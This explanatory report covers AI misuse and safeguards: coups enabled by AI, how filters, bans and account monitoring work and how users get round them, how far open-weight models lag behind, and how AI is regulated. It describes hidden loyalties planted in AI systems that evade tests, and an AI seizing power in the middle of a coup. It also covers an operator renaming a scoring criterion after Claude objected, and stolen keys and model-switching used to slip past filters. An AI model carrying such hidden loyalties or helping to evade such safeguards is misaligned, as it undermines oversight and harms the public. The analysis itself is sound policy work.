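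AI can also help a ruler choose obedient people. The Russian operation in the Central African Republic had Claude draft employment contracts that required loyalty to the country's president and to Russia. The operation also scored the radio station's staff on their articles and asked Claude whom to dismiss. When Claude objected to the political part of the scoring, the operator kept that part but renamed it something neutral.

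### The argument of "AI-Enabled Coups"

Even dictators now rely on soldiers to use force and on civil servants to govern, but *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that advanced AI could remove the need for their cooperation. If AI systems could do these jobs, a small group or even one person could seize power without persuading anyone else to take part.

Three developments would make this more likely:

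- AI systems that replace soldiers and officials could be loyal to one leader, where the people they replaced had some loyalty to the law or to the public.
- Someone involved in building a system could give it a secret loyalty. It would behave normally in tests and in daily use, and serve its hidden master when the time came.
- A few people could have the strongest AI to themselves, either because one project had pulled far ahead of its rivals or because its leaders kept the best models for their own use.

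The argument is about future systems that surpass the best human experts at developing weapons, planning strategy and breaking into computers. *AI-enabled coups*, a summary by Forethought, the research organisation behind the study, lists heads of leading AI projects, heads of state and military officials as the most likely plotters. It describes such a coup as possible even in established democracies.

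*Tom Davidson on how AI-enabled coups could allow a tiny group* (Wiblin, 2025) distinguishes three routes to power, which would require very different amounts of new technology.

| Route | Whose refusal would matter less | What the plotter would still need |
|---|---|---|
| Turning an existing army against the government | Soldiers and officers | Armed machines already in service that accept the plotter's orders |
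| Building a private armed force | Soldiers and weapons engineers | Factories, materials and enough time before anyone intervenes |
| Dismantling checks and balances from within elected office | Officials, analysts and police | Courts and a parliament too weak to stop it |

The last route is the closest to what AI can already do, because much of the work is office work. A leader could use AI to find opponents, draft orders and check whether officials carried out those orders. The surveillance cases involved similar tasks, though in all of them people still chose the targets and would have had to make any arrests.

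### Would it work?

Someone plotting a coup with AI would have to trust it completely. One reader's comment on *AI-enabled coups* argues that the plotter could not easily have people supervise the AI while using it to seize power, so a system with aims of its own could take power for itself. This might deter a cautious plotter, but if a reckless one went ahead, the public would risk both a human coup and an AI takeover.

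Ordinary unreliability also matters, because nobody can rehearse a coup in full and a failed attempt usually leads to prison or worse. A hundred thousand machines running the same software could all make the same mistake at the same moment, which is unlikely with human soldiers. A hidden flaw, or an opponent who broke into the system, might stop every machine.

Parliaments, courts and other parts of the army may also have good AI. If their systems were as capable as the plotters', they could look for signs of a plot and plan against it, which is why the plotters' exclusive access to such systems matters so much to the argument. Equally capable AI would help much less after one side had taken control of the weapons.

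Coup plotters would depend on suppliers for chips, electricity, spare parts and often the model itself. A developer can close an account, but this does little once a government runs the model on its own machines, as the Malian system shows. Suppliers could do more to weaken a new regime over several years than to stop a coup that lasted a few days.

The need for people to apply physical force is probably the firmest limit for now. Somebody has to hold buildings, guard prisoners and patrol streets, and today's robots are poor at all of this. But machines could weaken this limit without replacing everyone. If controlling a country of ten million people took one soldier for every 50 inhabitants, a ruler would need 200,000 soldiers. If machines did 90% of the work, the ruler would need only 20,000, and could choose them for their loyalty and pay them well.

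## Who can get capable AI, and who can stop its misuse

Anyone who wants to misuse AI needs a model good enough for the job, so a lack of access can limit them, as a lack of money or explosives can. A company that runs its model on its own servers can refuse requests, watch for suspicious use and close accounts. People can avoid these controls by using stolen or resold access, or by waiting for someone to publish an open-weight model of similar ability.

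### What each safeguard can detect

Developers use several safeguards together because each draws on different information.

| Safeguard | Information it uses | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Training the model to refuse | The current conversation | Harmful requests that look like ordinary work |
| Filters, separate programs that check requests and replies | The text of each exchange | A purpose that the text doesn't reveal |
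| Account monitoring | Patterns of use, payment details and location | Individual customers of a reseller, who share one account |
| Investigators | All of this, plus tips from outside | Most accounts, because each investigation takes time |
| Identity checks | Who the user is and where they work | Thieves using a real customer's account |

Filters work best when the text reveals a dangerous subject. Anthropic's filters kept the bird flu researcher from using its stronger models, so the researcher used a weak one and switched to another when the company retired it. The weak models had looser filters because they could give little help with dangerous research. Looser filters are safe only while that remains true of the weakest available models, so developers will need to tighten them as those models improve.

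Strict filters can also lead people to switch to other models. The Chinese developer Zhipu, known abroad as Z.ai, tried to copy hacking skills from Claude Fable, the strongest Claude model open to the public. According to Anthropic, filters spoiled the results and Zhipu gave up. Its employees then switched to an older Claude model and another American company's best model, which they thought had weaker safeguards.

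Filters did little against the dating studio or the Moscow procurement manager, whose requests looked like ordinary role-play and office work. Anthropic often catches accounts like the studio's, whatever they write, because they come through known resale networks. The procurement manager was breaking the company's ban on use from Russia. A fraudster with a normal account in a permitted country would show neither sign, since the account would not come through a resale network or break the location rules.

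Monitoring a whole account can reveal misuse that single requests don't. If each request in a harmful project has a 1% chance of raising a flag, 500 requests will raise about five flags on average. But if an innocent user's requests each have a 0.1% chance, 500 of them have a 39% chance of raising at least one. One flag is therefore weak evidence, and somebody has to look at the pattern of requests before closing the account.

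Outsiders sometimes supply context that an AI company lacks. A tip from researchers who track Wagner, the Russian mercenary group, led Anthropic to the account behind the radio operation in the Central African Republic. Anthropic could see how the operator produced the material but had to rely on other sources to learn what happened after it was broadcast.

### Bans and resold access

Users whose accounts are banned can open new ones. Anthropic banned the operator whose platform served virologists, helped take down the networks that carried its traffic, and warned other AI companies, but the operator returned within days. When Anthropic closed nearly 5,000 accounts that it attributed to the Chinese technology group Alibaba, the traffic quickly moved to a second set of accounts.

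The sooner a developer bans each account used for misuse, the more the user must spend on replacements. If a replacement account costs $50 and lasts a month, bans cost the user less than $2 a day. If the developer bans each account after two hours, round-the-clock use costs $600 a day. A government could afford that, but many small criminals could not.

Criminals also use AI through access stolen from others. A business that builds a product on a commercial model receives a key, a kind of password, and any use of the key is billed to its account. Someone who steals the key can sell it or run AI at the owner's expense, and the activity appears to come from a legitimate customer. The activist who attacked European political organisations relied entirely on stolen keys for a month. In the ShinyHunters cases, an attacker used one victim's key for about three weeks to attack others.

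Checking the account holder's identity doesn't prevent this, because the account holder is genuine. The key's owner may be the first to notice, from an unexpected bill, and can reduce the damage by setting a spending limit.

Buyers of resold access may get cheated too. One Russian- and Ukrainian-speaking group, GTG-50021, advertised cheap access to Claude, but secretly passed customers' requests to a different model and stole the customers' login details to sell to other resellers. Such cheating should hold down prices and put off some buyers, as in the markets for stolen bank passwords.

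Unreleased models are harder to access. GTG-50020, a Russian-speaking criminal who had previously attacked hotel-booking firms, attacked about 30 AI companies in four days in search of an unreleased Claude model. Anthropic says the attacker tried more than a dozen approaches and all of them failed. But thieves can also target any outside organisation that receives early access to a model.

### Models that nobody can take back

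A developer who publishes a model's weights permanently gives up most of these controls. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* explains that monitoring, filters and bans all depend on controlling access. The developer also cannot withdraw the model once people have copied it. Developers can still train an open-weight model to refuse requests, but users can often reverse that training, and refusals barely interfered with AISI's tests of recent open-weight models.

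Openness also has benefits. A hospital can run an open model on its own computers without sending patients' records to anyone, and no supplier can change or discontinue it. Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026) describes a New Zealand broadcaster building speech models for the Māori language and East African farmers diagnosing crop disease on a phone with no signal. A model small enough for a phone is far weaker than those that worry security agencies, so restricting only the most dangerous releases would not affect it.

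Researchers measure how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones by finding how long ago a closed model first performed equally well. Raschka (2026) measured the lag in general ability on 3 December 2026 in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*. Barry reports the research group Epoch AI's measurement of the lag in hacking in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

| Measured by | Ability | Open-weight model | Lag |
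|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | Short hacking tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| AISI | Attacks on simulated networks | GLM-5.2 | Almost 7 months |
| Barry | Hacking | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |
| Raschka | General, best model overall | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days |
| Raschka | General, best American model | Amazon Ergo | 177 days |

These figures depend on the date as well as the models. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November, and the lag had grown to 93 days by December because no better open-weight model had appeared. Through most of 2025, AISI measured a lag of 6 to 10 months in hacking, so its later figures suggest the gap has narrowed.

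The measured lag also depends on the test. An earlier analysis, *How far behind are open models?*, found a lag of 4–6 months on public tests but 8–10 months on private ones. Developers may train their models on public test questions, which would make open-weight models look closer to the best than they are. Companies may also have had equally good closed models long before releasing them, and the published lags don't include that time.

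A model can also be close to the best in general ability but much weaker at something dangerous. Kimi K3 was 95 days behind in general ability when it came out. But *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reports that it scored 32.2% in a British and American government assessment of hacking ability, while top American models averaged 76.2%. That assessment, NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), included a test of whether it could turn known weaknesses into working attacks.

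Kimi's developer, Moonshot, then tried to limit this ability. It removed material about hacking from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro but kept general programming skills, according to *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026). The company said it didn't want to publish a model that extended the limits of what AI could do in hacking. This is one of the few safeguards that still work after a model is published, because nobody can unlock a skill the model never learned, although somebody with enough money and expertise could still teach it.

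Closed models may also help open-weight developers catch up through distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on another model's answers. Anthropic says that seven Chinese laboratories have done this covertly with Claude, and attributes more than 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026 to Alibaba alone. Zhipu tried to copy hacking skills shortly before it released GLM-5.3, which became the leading open-weight model for hacking. Anthropic competes with these companies, and it has not shown how much of GLM-5.3's ability came from copying.

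Its own research found that distillation can pass on dangerous abilities in biology and hacking even when the copied exchanges contain little about either subject. Distillation doesn't pass on the safeguards. If that is right, catching fraudulent accounts protects the public from misuse of future open-weight models as well as misuse of Claude.

### What a few months are worth

If open-weight models lag closed ones by six months, defenders have that long after a closed model gains a dangerous ability before anyone can download a similar model without the same safeguards. They have less time if somebody steals access to the closed model, and more if developers hold back the open-weight version.

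Open-weight models may soon catch up with closed models in some hacking abilities. AISI recorded one of its largest jumps in these abilities in April 2026, when it tested Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. If open-weight models lag by 4–7 months, comparable ones would appear between August and November 2026, though AISI warned that its figures did not predict whether open-weight models would match such jumps. If the lag of 6–7 months also applies to the models that broke into AISI's hardest test network, an open-weight model could do the same by mid-2027.

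Anthropic judged in September 2026 that its newest model could meaningfully help someone with basic training make a known biological weapon. If open-weight models trail by three to seven months, one would match this ability between December 2026 and April 2027. This estimate is rough because AISI cautions against applying its hacking results to other abilities, and Kimi K3 shows that a model can trail far behind in one field.

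Someone who can download a model may still be unable to run it, because the largest models need data-centre computers. A criminal can rent these, but the rental company may notice what its customer is doing. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* cites a 2025 finding that models small enough for a home graphics card match the best models within about a year. So someone who wants complete privacy may have to wait longer for the same capability than someone willing to rent.

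Cost is less of an obstacle. A long run on one of AISI's simulated networks cost about $85 with the closed models from late 2025 and early 2026, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek's model didn't get as far, but an attacker could run it about 70 times for the price of one run with a closed model.

### Giving defenders a head start

Developers can use the delay to give trusted defenders a new ability before releasing it to the public. Anthropic's Project Glasswing, which began on 7 April 2026, let about 50 organisations use Claude Mythos Preview to search their own software for weaknesses. By June they had found more than 10,000 serious weaknesses, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), and the company was adding about 150 more organisations.

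The total was much larger by autumn. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) reports at least 129,000 verified weaknesses between April and July, plus 5,500 that Anthropic found by October in open-source software, whose code anyone may read and use. Anthropic had rated more than 33,000 of them high or critical. Only some partners answered its survey, so Anthropic believes the true impact is at least five times larger. That estimate may be too high if partners with more to report were more likely to answer.

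Finding a software weakness protects users only once someone fixes it. *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), by the security company VulnCheck, examines Anthropic's public list of reports to open-source projects. Anthropic had marked only 217 of the 37,966 findings as fixed. Since September, the list had gained nearly 12,000 findings but only 15 fixes. The developers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, had rejected 19 of 34 published reports.

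The comparison makes the project look worse than it is. Most of the 37,966 were probably unchecked, since Anthropic had verified only about 5,500 open-source weaknesses by October. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) also notes that outsiders can't see what partners such as Microsoft and Cisco repair in their own products. Even so, 217 fixes in seven months is about 31 a month, and 5,500 would take almost 15 years at that rate. Many open-source projects depend on a few volunteers, who now have far more reports to read because of AI but no extra time to read them.

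VulnCheck counted 442 publicly catalogued weaknesses credited to Anthropic, and attackers had exploited two of them. Most may have been unimportant, or defenders may have repaired the important ones in time.

Anthropic has since widened access through its Cyber Verification Program, which checks who users are and relaxes safeguards according to their work. The first level, Defense Access, covers tasks such as analysing malicious programs. The second, Red Team Access, adds authorised test attacks. A small number of organisations that test safety systems get a third level, which has the fewest safeguards.

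The Hacker News reports a test of these access levels on 50 security tasks with Claude Opus 5.5. Filters blocked every task for an ordinary user and 46 for a user with Defense Access. They blocked none for a user with Red Team Access, who completed 34, the same number as with no safeguards. Developers can therefore give two people very different help with the same request. This approach relies on developers vetting users carefully and on users protecting their accounts, which Anthropic says criminals have already targeted.

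### Restrict the model or protect the target?

Supporters of restriction argue that controlling a few developers is easier than protecting every possible victim. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI, a research group on AI risk, told The Next Web that the industry "shouldn't open-source dangerous capabilities" (*Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*). He argued that a ransomware gang can change tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can change its defences.

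Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, take the opposite view in their 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology". They argue that a request for a persuasive email doesn't show whether the email is for marketing or phishing, so a model that refused all such requests would block honest work. They want the main defences downstream of the model, in tools such as email filters and browsers, which can check where a message came from and where its links lead. They also warn that keeping models scarce is a fragile policy, because society would be unprepared when one became widely available.

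The five biology cases support Narayanan and Kapoor's point about purpose, but Anthropic concluded from them that it should check the user as well as the request. Checking users answers part of their objection for researchers at known institutions. It helps less with the millions of people who write emails, because no company could investigate each of them.

The lag weakens the case for relying on restriction. Only a few companies have the most capable models, just as only a few banks served the spam trade, but open-weight developers in several countries can offer substitutes within months. A restriction would last only if most of those developers agreed to it or their governments forced them to comply.

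Defenders would also lose useful tools. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, used the open-weight model GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's test agents broke into its systems in July 2026. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos considers that overstated. Hugging Face's successful defence doesn't show that an organisation with less technical skill, such as a town council, could do the same.

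Much of the disagreement comes down to how quickly the target can adapt, which varies by field.

| Harm | How quickly defences can change | What a delay of several months offers |
|---|---|---|
| Computer intrusion | Days to write a repair, often much longer until everyone installs it | Time to find and repair serious weaknesses |
| Fraud | Banks can change their rules; millions of customers learn slowly | Little, because older models already deceive people well |
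| Biological weapons | Close to a year for even a very fast vaccine | Time to extend DNA screening, but too little for a new vaccine |
| Repression | Victims may have no independent court to protect them | Little against a state that already runs its own model |

The case for downstream defence is strongest in software, but even there a fix can help attackers. Open-source projects often publish a fix before users receive the update, and a skilled reader can work out from it what was wrong. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned such fixes to the Firefox browser into working attacks on six releases, for about $1,000 each. If weaknesses are found faster, updates therefore need to reach users faster too, or each fix will reveal a weakness that many people still have.

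Protecting people against a new disease takes longer than updating software. In the Covid pandemic, the first thoroughly tested vaccines were approved about 11 months after the virus's genetic sequence was published, and most of the world waited longer for a dose. Even 11 months is longer than any of the measured lags in hacking or the current general lag. A single mistake could also kill thousands of people, so delaying a dangerous model is much more valuable for disease than for fraud, even if the delay is short and inconveniences many honest scientists.

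For fraud, Narayanan and Kapoor have the stronger argument. The models of 2024 and 2025 could already write convincing messages, and restricting future releases will not remove the many that are open-weight. Holding suspicious payments, however, stops a thief regardless of which model wrote the message.

Neither approach does much to protect citizens from a government that wants to watch them. A ban did little in Mali, and the downstream defences are courts, journalists and elections, which a repressive government may already control.

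### Too many cases for the police

Blocking a request or stopping a payment leaves the offender free to try again, and only the police can make arrests. Police forces were already short of staff before capable AI became widely available. Britain's National Audit Office reported in 2022 that fraud made up about two fifths of crime against individuals in England and Wales, but only around 1% of police staff worked on it.

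The FBI received about a million complaints in 2025. Spending an hour on each would occupy about 600 full-time employees for a year. AI could do much of this first reading and link victims who had paid the same account or received similar messages. That would help investigators find the large gangs, because many small losses may look unimportant until somebody connects them.

Detectives would still have to obtain evidence, persuade foreign police to cooperate and take cases to court. If AI doubled the number of promising leads but there were no more detectives, each lead would get half as much of their time. Developers also provide leads by reporting what they find, as Anthropic did in many of its September cases. Their reports are most useful when the suspect lives where the police can make an arrest.

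### Legal duties on developers

Companies began limiting misuse mostly by choice. Bengio and colleagues report that twelve companies published or updated plans in 2025 for managing the risks of their most capable models. They found that most such measures were still voluntary in February 2026, but that a few jurisdictions were making some compulsory.

The European Union has gone furthest in regulating AI developers. Its AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to test them, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Developers of open-weight models are exempt from some of the Act's paperwork, but these duties still apply if the model has systemic risk.

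The duties have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. It can evaluate a model, restrict its sale and fine the developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act doesn't cover AI used only for military, defence or national security purposes, so it leaves out much of what intelligence services do.

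American rules are looser. A California law in effect since January 2026 requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans and report critical incidents. The White House has a voluntary framework for reviewing the hacking risk of some closed models, but The Next Web reports that it has not so far covered open-weight models. According to Mozilla, the federal government debated a ban on open-weight models in the summer of 2026 and decided against it.

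In October 2026, China proposed rules that would ban exports of AI technology for generating malicious programs and restrict exports of tools that find software weaknesses. The draft was still open for comment that month. How far the rules would apply to general-purpose models matters a great deal, because Chinese companies publish the most capable open-weight ones.

All these rules work best before a model's release, when its developer can still add safeguards, remove an ability or delay publication. The Commission could order a company to withdraw an open-weight model from the European market, but people who had already downloaded it would keep their copies.
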